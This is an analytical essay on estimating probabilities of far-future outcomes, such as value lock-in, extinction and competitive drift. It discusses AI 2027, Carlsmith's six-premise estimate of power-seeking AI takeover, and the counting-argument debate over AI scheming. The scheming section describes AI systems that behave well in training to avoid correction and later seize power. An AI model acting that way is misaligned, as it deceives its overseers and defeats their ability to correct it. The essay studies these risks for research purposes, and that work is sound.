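Tversky and Kahneman wrote that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or set limits on its probability. But they warned against using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. A story about founders who solve alignment, sign a treaty and build a million-year institution may be good evidence that the institution is feasible, but it also leads readers to wrongly raise their estimate of its probability.

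Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, found that imagining many scenarios can harm forecasts more than imagining one. The economist Bryan Caplan describes the experiment in *Mind Wide Open* (Bet On It). Tetlock asked experts to imagine various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average expert's total for Canada was 158 per cent. The experts also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, which made their forecasts less accurate.

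The exercise did the most harm to open-minded experts who specialised in the country concerned. Experts with one big theory were more inclined to dismiss odd possibilities, which protected them. But Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were also more likely to deny that history could easily have gone another way, so they may leave real possibilities off the list.

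In a talk published by Edge, Tetlock calls a total above one a warning sign of incoherence. Dividing every figure by the total makes them add up to one, but it can leave most of the distortion in place. Suppose an expert starts with an 80 per cent chance that Canada stays together and a 20 per cent chance that it breaks up. After imagining three kinds of break-up, she gives each of them 26 per cent and leaves the 80 per cent unchanged, for a total of 158 per cent. Dividing by 1.58 gives about 51 per cent for unity and 49 per cent for a break-up, so the chance of a break-up has more than doubled because she imagined three ways it could happen. Apart from the total, these figures are invented.

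A better approach is to assign probabilities to the broad categories first and then divide each one among its parts. In the study of heart attacks, 65 per cent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. Asking first for the percentage of men over 55 reduced this to 31 per cent. When the researchers asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and included the number over 55, only 11 per cent made the mistake. A forecaster could similarly imagine 100 civilisations like ours and divide them among the six rows, placing each in only one row. Nobody has tested whether this works for million-year forecasts, but it at least makes double counting easy to see.

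### *AI 2027* as a whole and in parts

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, is probably the best-known detailed story about advanced AI. It describes, often month by month, how a leading American company uses AI to speed up its own research while China tries to catch up. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues and misaligned AI kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down and makes its AI safer, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

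The team wanted the story to predict the future as accurately as possible. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would plausibly happen next, and added the more hopeful ending after finishing the other. They presented the result as a best guess rather than a confident forecast of every event, and warned that their uncertainty grew substantially after 2026. When they published it, they considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year for AI to reach the decisive level of ability, but their median dates were later.

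The most likely year for an event can still be improbable. Suppose an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening in 2027, no more than a 15 per cent chance of happening in any other single year, and a 65 per cent chance of happening after 2027. Then 2027 is the best single guess, but the event will probably happen later.

The same thing happens to a story with many steps. If it has ten turning points, and each has an 80 per cent chance of going as described once the earlier ones have done so, the probability of the whole is:

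0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

The ten-claim story has about an 11 per cent chance of being right at every turning point, even though each step is much more likely than not. It may still be more probable than any rival story with as much detail. The figures are invented, and *AI 2027* contains far more than ten claims.

It is a mistake to reject an outcome because one story leading to it is improbable. AI could kill humanity without a company like the one in *AI 2027*, and the probability of extinction has to include all the other routes. Critics often pick one weak step in a particular disaster scenario and conclude that disaster in general is unlikely, which follows only if the other routes are unlikely too.

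The way a forecaster breaks up a problem can also raise or lower the estimate. Suppose forecasters won't give any step or route a probability above 99 per cent or below 1 per cent. A sceptic who lists 100 steps that must all succeed will then give the outcome at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, while a believer who lists 100 independent routes to the same outcome will give it at least 63 per cent.

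In early 2026, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. They found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, an event the story placed two years after publication would come about three years after it.

That is a respectable result for a detailed forecast, and it is useful evidence about the speed of AI progress, but much weaker evidence about end-states. The predictions for 2025 were the closest to the time of writing, and both endings share them, so their accuracy cannot favour the ending in which humanity dies over the one in which it survives. To favour either ending, a forecaster would need evidence that is more likely in that ending than in the other.

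### Counting possibilities

Someone with no idea how likely the outcomes are might give each the same probability. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. It works well for a fair die, because the six faces are physically alike and the throw does not favour any of them. A list of end-states has no such symmetry, so the answer depends on how the forecaster happens to divide it:

| Outcomes on the list | Weight of each | Chance of fixed values |
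|---|---|---|
| Fixed values; anything else | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed values; extinction; unchecked competition; anything else | 25% | 25% |
| Values fixed by one state; by a pact; by AI systems; anything else | 25% | 75% |

All three lists are exclusive and exhaustive, so a forecaster with no evidence favouring any heading can get 25, 50 or 75 per cent depending on the list, and could get almost any other figure from a list with more headings.

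Using a continuous scale does not help, because spreading probability evenly gives different answers depending on which quantity we measure. Suppose all we know about an institution is that its expected lifetime is between 1 and 1,000 years. If every lifetime in that range is equally likely, the chance that it exceeds 500 years is about 50 per cent. But the same range corresponds to a yearly rate of collapse between 1 and 0.001. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the chance of an expected lifetime above 500 years is only about 0.1 per cent.

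The best-known dispute about counting in AI safety concerns scheming. A scheming AI behaves well in training so that its developers won't change its goals and it can gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined how likely this is in *Scheming AIs* (2023). One argument he considers is based on how many different goals would lead an AI to do well in training. An AI that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals, such as doing what its training rewards. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because almost any would give it a reason to behave well. On this argument, there are many more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well, so training will probably produce a schemer, other things being equal.

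Carlsmith relied on what he called a "hazy" counting argument rather than this strict version. He argued only that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training will avoid it. Overall, he estimated a probability of about 25 per cent that an AI trained with standard methods and capable enough to scheme would be a schemer.

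Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) criticised the argument by showing that the same reasoning would lead to a false conclusion about ordinary neural networks. Of the functions that match any given set of training examples, vastly more give nonsense on new inputs than get them right. If training picked evenly among these functions, networks would memorise their examples and fail at everything else, but in practice they often do well on new inputs. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting goals provides no evidence about which goals training will produce, and they blamed the principle of indifference for the mistake.

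Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that they should have counted parameter settings instead. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so we should ask how many settings produce each kind of network. Simple, general solutions may correspond to many more settings than complicated, useless ones, which would explain why networks often succeed on new inputs. There might still be many schemers when counted this way.

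This reply preserves the idea of a counting argument but makes it much less simple. Its defenders now have to show that schemers take up a large share of the possible settings and that training does not steer away from them. Neither claim follows from the fact that a schemer could have many different goals. Carlsmith's hazy version is easier to defend because it is a weaker claim, but "substantial weight" could mean 5 per cent or 50.

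Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The failure of the counting argument is not enough to justify such a low figure, because defeating one argument for a claim is not evidence against the claim. They also argue that networks have no separate goal slot that training could fill with almost anything, and their estimate depends heavily on whether that is right.

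Likewise, fixed values are not more likely than extinction just because they could take more forms. Forethought argues that an institution could preserve almost any set of values, and there is no limit to how many sets people could invent. There are far fewer ways for everyone to be dead, but wars and engineered diseases do not make every possible future equally likely.

### Narrow targets

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) makes the related argument that a flourishing future is a narrow target that people are unlikely to hit by default. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in that series, he and Fin Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

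*No Easy Eutopia* compares reaching a great future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The voyage is more likely to succeed if the island is large and near, and also if the ship has good navigation and a crew trying to get there. The paper deals only with the island's size and position. It considers how likely good futures would be without a serious effort to find the best ones, and concludes that the island is small.

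The value of a future may be the product of several factors, so that doing badly on any one of them ruins the whole. Suppose, for example, that five factors each have a score between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the five scores multiplied together. If the scores are random and independent, with every value equally likely, the probability that the product exceeds one half is less than 0.1 per cent. With only one factor, it would be 50 per cent.

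But if people care about all five factors and manage to raise each score to 0.9, the product is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the future is mostly great. The range of outcomes that count as mostly great is as narrow as before. The calculation that gave less than 0.1 per cent was right for outcomes reached at random, but it does not apply when people competently steer towards a good one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge two ways a society might hit a narrow target. Most people might find the right moral view and act on it, or some people might find it and get most of what they want through trade and compromise. MacAskill thinks neither is likely enough to rely on, which is a claim about moral agreement and bargaining rather than about the size of the target.

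MacAskill thinks that, if humanity survives this century, we should expect a future less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible ones. That figure is an average value, and very different sets of probabilities could produce it. An average of 10 per cent could come from a 10 per cent chance of a perfect future and a 90 per cent chance of a worthless one, or from the certainty of a future one-tenth as good as it could be, with no chance of a mostly great one.

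## Estimating whether anyone would bring it about

Suppose a million-year institution would probably work if the great powers tried to build one. Whether it will ever exist still depends on whether the technology arrives and whether anyone powerful enough then makes the attempt. A forecaster can combine the three estimates by multiplying them:

P(outcome by deliberate attempt) = P(technology) × P(attempt | technology) × P(success | technology and attempt)

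The vertical bar means "given", so each estimate assumes that everything before it has already happened. As an illustration, give the technology an 80 per cent chance of arriving before the forecaster's horizon, the attempt 30 per cent and success 50 per cent:

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12

Suppose the forecaster finds a feasibility argument convincing and raises the chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent. The probability of the institution rises to about 22 per cent. Even certain success would bring it only to 24 per cent, because nobody makes an attempt in the other 76 per cent of futures. A feasibility argument might also encourage people to try, but only if there are people held back by doubts about success.

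The chance of the technology has the most outside evidence of the three estimates. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the forecast in 2025 was a 77 per cent chance of AGI, on one definition, by 2045 and a 90 per cent chance by 2100. Those figures are a little too high for this purpose if AI with the right stabilising features takes longer to develop than AGI.

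### Repeated chances

A civilisation may get more than one chance to bring a future about. If it makes five independent attempts, each with a 12 per cent probability of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47 per cent.

Real chances would not be independent, because they would all need the same technology. They might also all fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in every known method of alignment. The table uses the same invented figures of 80, 30 and 50 per cent and varies only what the five chances have in common.

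| What the chances share | At least one success in five | Limit with endless chances |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 100% |
| Whether the technology exists | 45% | 80% |
| Whether it exists, and whether any attempt would work | 33% | 40% |
| Everything | 12% | 12% |

The limits matter most over a million years. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the technology never arrives or never works, no number of attempts can raise the probability of success above 40 per cent.

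Attempts also affect one another. Later founders might learn from a failure, or it might frighten everyone out of trying again. One government's attempt could push a rival into starting its own. A dominant institution, once built, would stop anyone else from building another.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but his odds on prediction markets were 74 per cent.

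This is the main example in a post by Yudkowsky about what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into stages, multiplies their probabilities and gets a misleadingly small answer. The multiplication is correct as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. Yudkowsky mainly objects that people don't change their later estimates enough when they imagine the earlier stages going well.

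A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage, and a 90 per cent chance that he was a weak one, with a 40 per cent chance at each. His chance of passing the first stage is then 45 per cent. Using that figure for all six stages gives 0.45⁶, or 0.8 per cent. The correct calculation treats the two kinds of candidate separately:

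(0.1 × 0.9⁶) + (0.9 × 0.4⁶) ≈ 0.057

This is about seven times as high. Each stage that Trump passes is evidence that he is strong, so after four the chance that he is strong has risen from 10 to 74 per cent. His chance of passing the last two is now about 64 per cent.

The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, which calls the fallacy "purported", says Silver may have been right to consider Trump a long shot in 2015. It says his mistake was more likely the assumption that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have at best an even chance at each remaining one.

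The same correction applies to the chance that an attempt at a million-year institution succeeds. If most of the great powers have agreed to hand their armies over to a jointly designed AI system, they have probably watched similar systems work for years and found a way to inspect each other's machines. Success is more likely in that world than in an average world with AGI. An attempt can also be evidence against success, since a reckless government might try because it overrates its own methods.

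Reluctance to give high probabilities makes the problem worse, as it does for the sceptic who lists 100 steps. The markets' 74 per cent for Trump's last two stages implied about 90 per cent for one and 80 per cent for the other. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially likely to avoid figures that high.

His harshest criticism was of Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. But a commenter on the post pointed out that the conditioning is hard to do. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3 per cent chance that the freezing and storage would go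 well. If both went well, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds at nearly every later step.

Kaufman's reply on the first point is good, and the method remains sound overall. Forecasters who avoid it still have to judge whether each step will happen, and they may not notice how many steps there are.

Another mistake is leaving out other routes to the outcome, since the three-term chain covers only institutions that someone deliberately sets up. If a misaligned AI had a 5 per cent chance of taking over and locking in its own values, and the two routes were mutually exclusive, the total in the first example would rise from 12 to 17 per cent. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that adding up many routes can make an estimate too high.

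### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance of an AI takeover with a well-known chain of six premises about what would happen by 2070. The premises concern APS systems, Carlsmith's term for AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research or persuasion, makes plans to reach its objectives, and understands how gaining power over people would help it do so.

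The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, how likely the same premises were. Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each percentage in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, except in the column that shows Carlsmith's figures multiplied together.

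| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Carlsmith's product so far | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
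| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% | 40% |

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith multiplies his probabilities for all six premises and gets about 5 per cent.

Only his first premise is about whether the technology is possible, and he gives it 65 per cent. Most of the later fall in probability comes from doubts about what people would do. For example, he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and he expects companies and governments to try hard to avoid mistakes that cost trillions. But he is pessimistic about international coordination and thinks less responsible developers would put pressure on the rest.

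Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage problem. He tried restating the argument with three premises instead of six, assigned them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. Using low and high guesses for each premise gave answers ranging from about 1 to 40 per cent.

He also points out that his product is a lower limit on the risk from power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

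By May 2022, his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. The note announcing this gives only the total, but small changes to the premises could double the original figure. For example, it would double if the first five premises rose by at most 12 points each, to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent, and the last stayed at 95.

The superforecasters' median estimates for the six premises multiply to about 0.2 per cent, but their median estimate for all six together was 1 per cent. One would expect a gap like this if they had not conditioned fully on the earlier premises. It could also arise because the median forecaster may differ from one premise to the next, so the medians need not multiply to the median estimate for the whole argument.

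Carlsmith and the superforecasters give similar probabilities that AI will do a trillion dollars of damage, at 14 per cent and about 10 per cent respectively. They differ more over whether the damage would grow until humanity permanently lost control, which Carlsmith thinks is eight times as likely as the superforecasters do. They also disagree about whether losing control would be a catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely an ethical question. He lowered his estimate somewhat after seeing the results, but the superforecasters' written arguments did little to persuade him.

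The time horizon and the condition also matter. The superforecasters gave a 6 per cent chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, given that AGI arrives by 2070. They gave AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2070.

### Motives for fixing a civilisation's values

Carlsmith could appeal to ordinary commercial incentives, because companies want capable AI whether or not it is dangerous. But a deliberate lock-in of values would happen only if people wanted the stability itself or something that requires it.

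Fear for their own safety might be enough to make rulers seek lasting stability. Forethought argues that AGI could speed up the social and technological changes that lead to wars and shifts of power, so people might live through many upheavals in a single year. Rulers who wanted to stay alive and in office for even a normal lifetime would then have to make society much more stable than it would otherwise be. Once they had set up the inspections and enforcement, extending that stability might take little more effort.

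Longer lives would strengthen this motive. A ruler who expects to die at 80 gains nothing personally from the regime surviving after that. MacAskill points out that someone who could live indefinitely would have a selfish reason to entrench the existing order, even if they didn't care what happened after their death.

Many rulers have also wanted to make their beliefs permanent. MacAskill's examples include Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. These cases are good evidence that people with power will try to suppress rival values. They are weaker evidence about who would try to fix values for a million years, because none of these rulers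 had that option.

People who don't want to rule may still fear what their rivals would do. Democrats and fascists, for example, might each worry that the other will one day take over. MacAskill suggests that failing to lock in one's own values could then seem morally reckless.

Some motives lead to much narrower kinds of stability. Forethought mentions a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation, and lasting protection for individual freedom. People who are unsure what the future should look like might want only safe conditions in which later generations could keep thinking about it. A forecaster must decide which of these count. If a civilisation protects free debate and its main goals keep changing as a result, it remains open, however stable the protection is.

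Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Forethought expects that a world with AGI could be extremely rich, and people who already have nearly everything they want could pay for stability with little sacrifice. Some people would always value having more resources and care about the distant future as much as the present. They would have an even stronger reason to pay, because instability could waste most of the resources in space.

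### Obstacles to an attempt

Forethought thinks it would be much harder to get powerful groups to agree than to pay for the institution. AI might help, because countries with different values could design a system that represented a compromise between them and give it enough military power to enforce the deal. MacAskill describes how two countries might do this. They would need to verify that every military and police AI on both sides was loyal to the treaty, which would require understanding far better how AI systems work internally. The treaty could let them avoid the waste of economic conflict or war. He notes that such treaties would not have to be permanent.

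An AI-enforced treaty addresses the fear that the other side will break its promises, but the sides still have to agree on what to promise. Permanence could make that bargaining harder, because a country that accepts a poor deal for a million years can't hope for a better one later, as it could with a ten-year deal. Each side would also have to trust the enforcement system before giving it control of any weapons.

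Forethought grants that many people might also refuse to bind themselves, even if they liked the terms. But MacAskill imagines religious zealots and political extremists using future technology to make their own convictions unshakeable, partly to prove their loyalty. He also suggests that social pressure might lead ordinary people to make their abhorrence of certain views unshakeable too. How much this matters depends on whether such people hold power.

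In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) doubt that longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, will become locked in worldwide. Their reason is that people care most about themselves, those close to them and the near future. The same partiality hinders collective action on problems such as climate change.

Persson and Savulescu's argument is a reason to assign a lower probability to values being fixed by a global agreement made for the sake of distant generations. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a lock-in by rulers protecting themselves or their own group, since partiality is what would motivate them.

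Reluctant founders could also start with modest stability and extend it step by step, so a lock-in could still happen even if nobody planned for one that would last a million years.

MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that extensive control over the future will become possible this century, and fairly likely that some people will then try to exert it. But "some people" might lack the necessary power, or want control only for a few decades. To turn the motives and obstacles into a number, it helps to separate an attempt by one dominant power from an attempt by a pact. Suppose that, once the technology exists, there is a 25 per cent chance that one power becomes dominant, and a 40 per cent chance that it then tries to fix its values. If no power becomes dominant, there is a 10 per cent chance of an attempt by a pact. The chance of either attempt is:

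(0.25 × 0.4) + (0.75 × 0.1) = 0.175

These figures are invented, but splitting the estimate shows what evidence would change it. News that one country was pulling far ahead in AI would raise the chance of a dominant power and lower the chance of a pact. A successful inspection treaty would make a pact more likely.

With the earlier figures for technology and success, a 17.5 per cent chance of an attempt gives a 7 per cent chance of the institution. A 5 per cent chance of an attempt would give 2 per cent, and a 60 per cent chance would give 24 per cent. Reasonable people could hold any of these views, so the chance of an attempt probably adds more uncertainty than the feasibility of the institution does.

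### Valuable technologies that people did not pursue

History might narrow the range if it showed how often people use technologies that are feasible and valuable. The research group AI Impacts has collected cases in which they did not. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for technologies that someone could have expected to profit from but gave up because of expected harm to others or ethical concerns.

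AI Impacts has investigated three cases and estimated the value at stake in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*:

- Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example to reduce warming. AI Impacts puts its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of this century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back the experiments that would have to come first.
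- Some countries have turned away from nuclear power, at an estimated cost of $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents served as warnings.
- Vaccine challenge trials deliberately expose volunteers to a disease to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. For COVID-19 alone, the estimated cost of not using them was $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. The explanation AI Impacts gives is that the boards which approve research face more blame for harm they allow than for delays they cause.

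The page also lists possible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated, including human genetic engineering, airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Carlsmith gives similar examples. He thinks that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further than they have, and that people avoid human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

These cases show that people don't always act on a large incentive, but not how often they hold back. AI Impacts found candidates by brainstorming, asking others and searching written work, then chose promising ones to study. Because it was looking for technologies that people had resisted, its list leaves out the valuable ones they adopted. Without a count of those, we can't tell whether people resist one valuable technology in two or one in two thousand.

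To calculate a conversion rate, someone would need to list in advance technologies judged feasible and valuable, then count years later how many came into use. Even that rate would transfer poorly to a million-year institution, because most technologies spread when individual customers buy them, while the institution would require governments to agree on who holds power.

The three cases also cover only a few decades. A technology with a 1 per cent chance each year of coming into use would still have about a 60 per cent chance of remaining unused for fifty years. Fifty years of restraint is therefore weak evidence that people would hold back for a million years.

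The probability of an end-state also depends on how many people must act to bring it about. Suppose ten governments decide independently whether to use a technology, and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is only 35 per cent, so an end-state that any one of them could bring about alone would probably happen. If the end-state instead required consent from all ten, and each had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, its probability would be only 35 per cent. Some countries' rejection of nuclear power did not stop others from building reactors, but a few refusals could prevent a worldwide pact.

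Restraint is also easier when no rival gains an advantage from the technology, as with guns in isolated Japan.

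## Estimating the pull of competition and of moral agreement

Restraint often fails because a rival who shows none gains an advantage. If enough groups give in to that pressure for long enough, competition may push the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an evolutionary future.

The definition compares the actual future with what the dominant actors would have picked before the competition began. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody still counts as a chosen future if those actors could have agreed to it. An evolutionary future may be good, since the definition covers only how it came about.

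An evolutionary future is similar but not identical to "unchecked competition" in the list of end-states. Suppose competition changes people's values over a thousand years, and a world government then fixes the new values permanently. That is an evolutionary future, because competition determined which values the government fixed. But in a list of conditions a million years from now, it belongs under fixed values. A forecaster who used the probability of an evolutionary future for the competition row would count such cases in the wrong row.

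### Farming and other evidence of the pull

Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering does, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease, so most people would probably have rejected the change if given the choice, but Stone Age societies had no way to make a decision for the whole world.

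Farming shows that competition can change how almost everyone lives, and harm their health, without anyone deciding that it should. But it is a single case, and Assadi chose it because it fits. To find out how often competition removes things people value, someone would need to list valued practices that put people at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing which ones survived, and then count how many did.

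Some practices have survived competition so far. Many countries still restrict nuclear power, which probably makes their economies less competitive. For centuries, constitutions and religions have kept features that give their followers no obvious advantage.

Assadi gives two reasons this freedom might not last. First, many people today have far more than they need to survive, so they can spend the surplus on things that don't help them compete. Population growth could eventually use up that surplus if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth. Second, technology now changes too quickly for any set of institutions to remain the best long enough to spread everywhere. If technology stopped improving, competition would have time to remove whatever was less efficient.

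Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a race to settle space and argues that the colonists who reached the frontier would be those who spent their resources on going faster. His *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) defends looking a million years ahead by assuming that our descendants will have run into hard limits that we can already foresee. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) argues that activities such as art, humour and play might stop helping anyone to compete, and that preventing their loss would probably require a power able to coordinate the whole world.

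Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, described the mechanism more generally in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). When groups compete economically and militarily, those that adopt the most powerful technologies, and the institutions that suit them, tend to conquer the others or be copied by them. People may have many choices in the short run, but over a longer period the societies that survive are those that chose technologies and institutions that helped them compete.

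### Three conditions that could stop it

Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. Any of these would let people choose their future, but would not guarantee that they choose well or at all.

A world government could ban a practice even if whoever adopted it would gain an advantage. No state has ever ruled the whole world, although the growth of human societies from small bands to empires and superpowers suggests that a single government might come next. Today's international bodies have little power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can refuse to help a country with civilian nuclear power if it believes the country is building a bomb, but it cannot use force to stop that country.

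One country might instead conquer the rest after its economy pulled far ahead. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95 per cent. But Britain's output rose about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same factor would take a country from 15 per cent to only about 76 per cent. Even that might not be enough against opponents with nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its weapons give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

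Groups can also restrain themselves without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones and had a reason to watch for cheats. Similarly, countries agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

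Agreements are harder to reach when each side hides its strength or can't commit to keeping its word. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60–40 and avoid fighting, but the favoured country would then be stronger and might demand more. It could help if each country deposited money that it would lose by breaking the agreement, or if they jointly built machines to enforce the terms, like the military AI that MacAskill imagines for a treaty between two powers.

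Each side would have to trust a machine that its rival had helped to build. In 2015, a programming contest asked entrants to write inspection software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. The code had to look correct to expert readers but secretly allow cheating. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes. A programming language that allowed formal proofs of correctness might have blocked this trick, but the two sides could still misinterpret what the program was supposed to do.

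Finally, groups could ignore their competitors if defence became much easier than attack. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them by sea. The expansion of space could eventually protect whole clusters of galaxies by putting them out of each other's reach. However, a group would benefit only if it had competed well enough to still own something by then.

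### A lower bound with numbers

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three conditions, its probability must be at least the probability that all three are missing. Assadi writes this as:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | neither of the others)

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that no world government forms. If none does, there is a 60 per cent chance that strong coordination fails too, and if both are missing, there is a 50 per cent chance that defence has no strong advantage. The lower bound is then:

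0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18

These figures are invented, and Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate. He wants to show how much someone has to believe to dismiss an evolutionary future. The table uses the same chance of failure for each condition, given that the earlier ones have failed.

| Chance that each condition is missing | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 80% | 51% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 37% | 5% |
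| 20% | 0.8% |

Someone who wants to be 95 per cent sure that at least one condition will exist therefore needs only about 63 per cent confidence in each. That confidence is harder to justify than it sounds, because each later estimate must assume that the earlier conditions are absent, and people often adjust too little for this when they multiply. For example, if no world government has formed, one likely reason is that the major powers distrust one another, which also makes strong coordination less likely.

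The bound also depends on the assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing. But rivals might compete for ever without competition changing their values much. If the chance of an evolutionary future in that situation were 70 per cent, this route would contribute 0.18 × 0.7, or about 13 per cent, and 18 per cent would no longer be a lower bound.

An evolutionary future could also happen even when one of the conditions is met. A world government might do nothing to restrain competition, or it might collapse. Assadi points out that a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the Earth's remaining habitable time. If the chance of an evolutionary future in such cases is 10 per cent, this adds 0.82 × 0.1, or about 8 percentage points, for a total of about 21 per cent.

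All these figures assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI for long enough. If there is a 20 per cent chance that it does not, the total falls to about 17 per cent. Assadi makes a similar adjustment in a footnote to his formula.

### What it costs to care about something else

The assumption that competition removes every value except success depends on how much those values cost their holders, and on how often they have to pay. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One spends some of its income on music, leisure or care for the weak, and so falls 1 per cent further behind the other every year. Its share of their combined resources after *t* years is:

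0.99ᵗ / (1 + 0.99ᵗ)

If the group instead gives up 1 per cent of its resources once and then grows as fast as its rival, its share stays just below half.

| Cost of the group's values | Share after 100 years | Share after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth 1% slower every year | 27% | 0.004% |
| A single loss of 1% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

Even a tiny yearly disadvantage would be ruinous over a long enough period. A group that fell behind its rivals by one part in a million each year would shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size relative to them after a million years, about the same as if it fell behind by 1 per cent a year for a century.

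But a growth race cannot continue for a million years. Something that grows by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years becomes about 10⁸⁶ times as large, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Almost all of a million-year period must therefore pass with little or no growth. With a 1 per cent handicap, a group would have 27 per cent of the total if the race lasted for 100 years and 0.7 per cent if it lasted for 500. The outcome after that would depend on whether the larger group could seize the rest.

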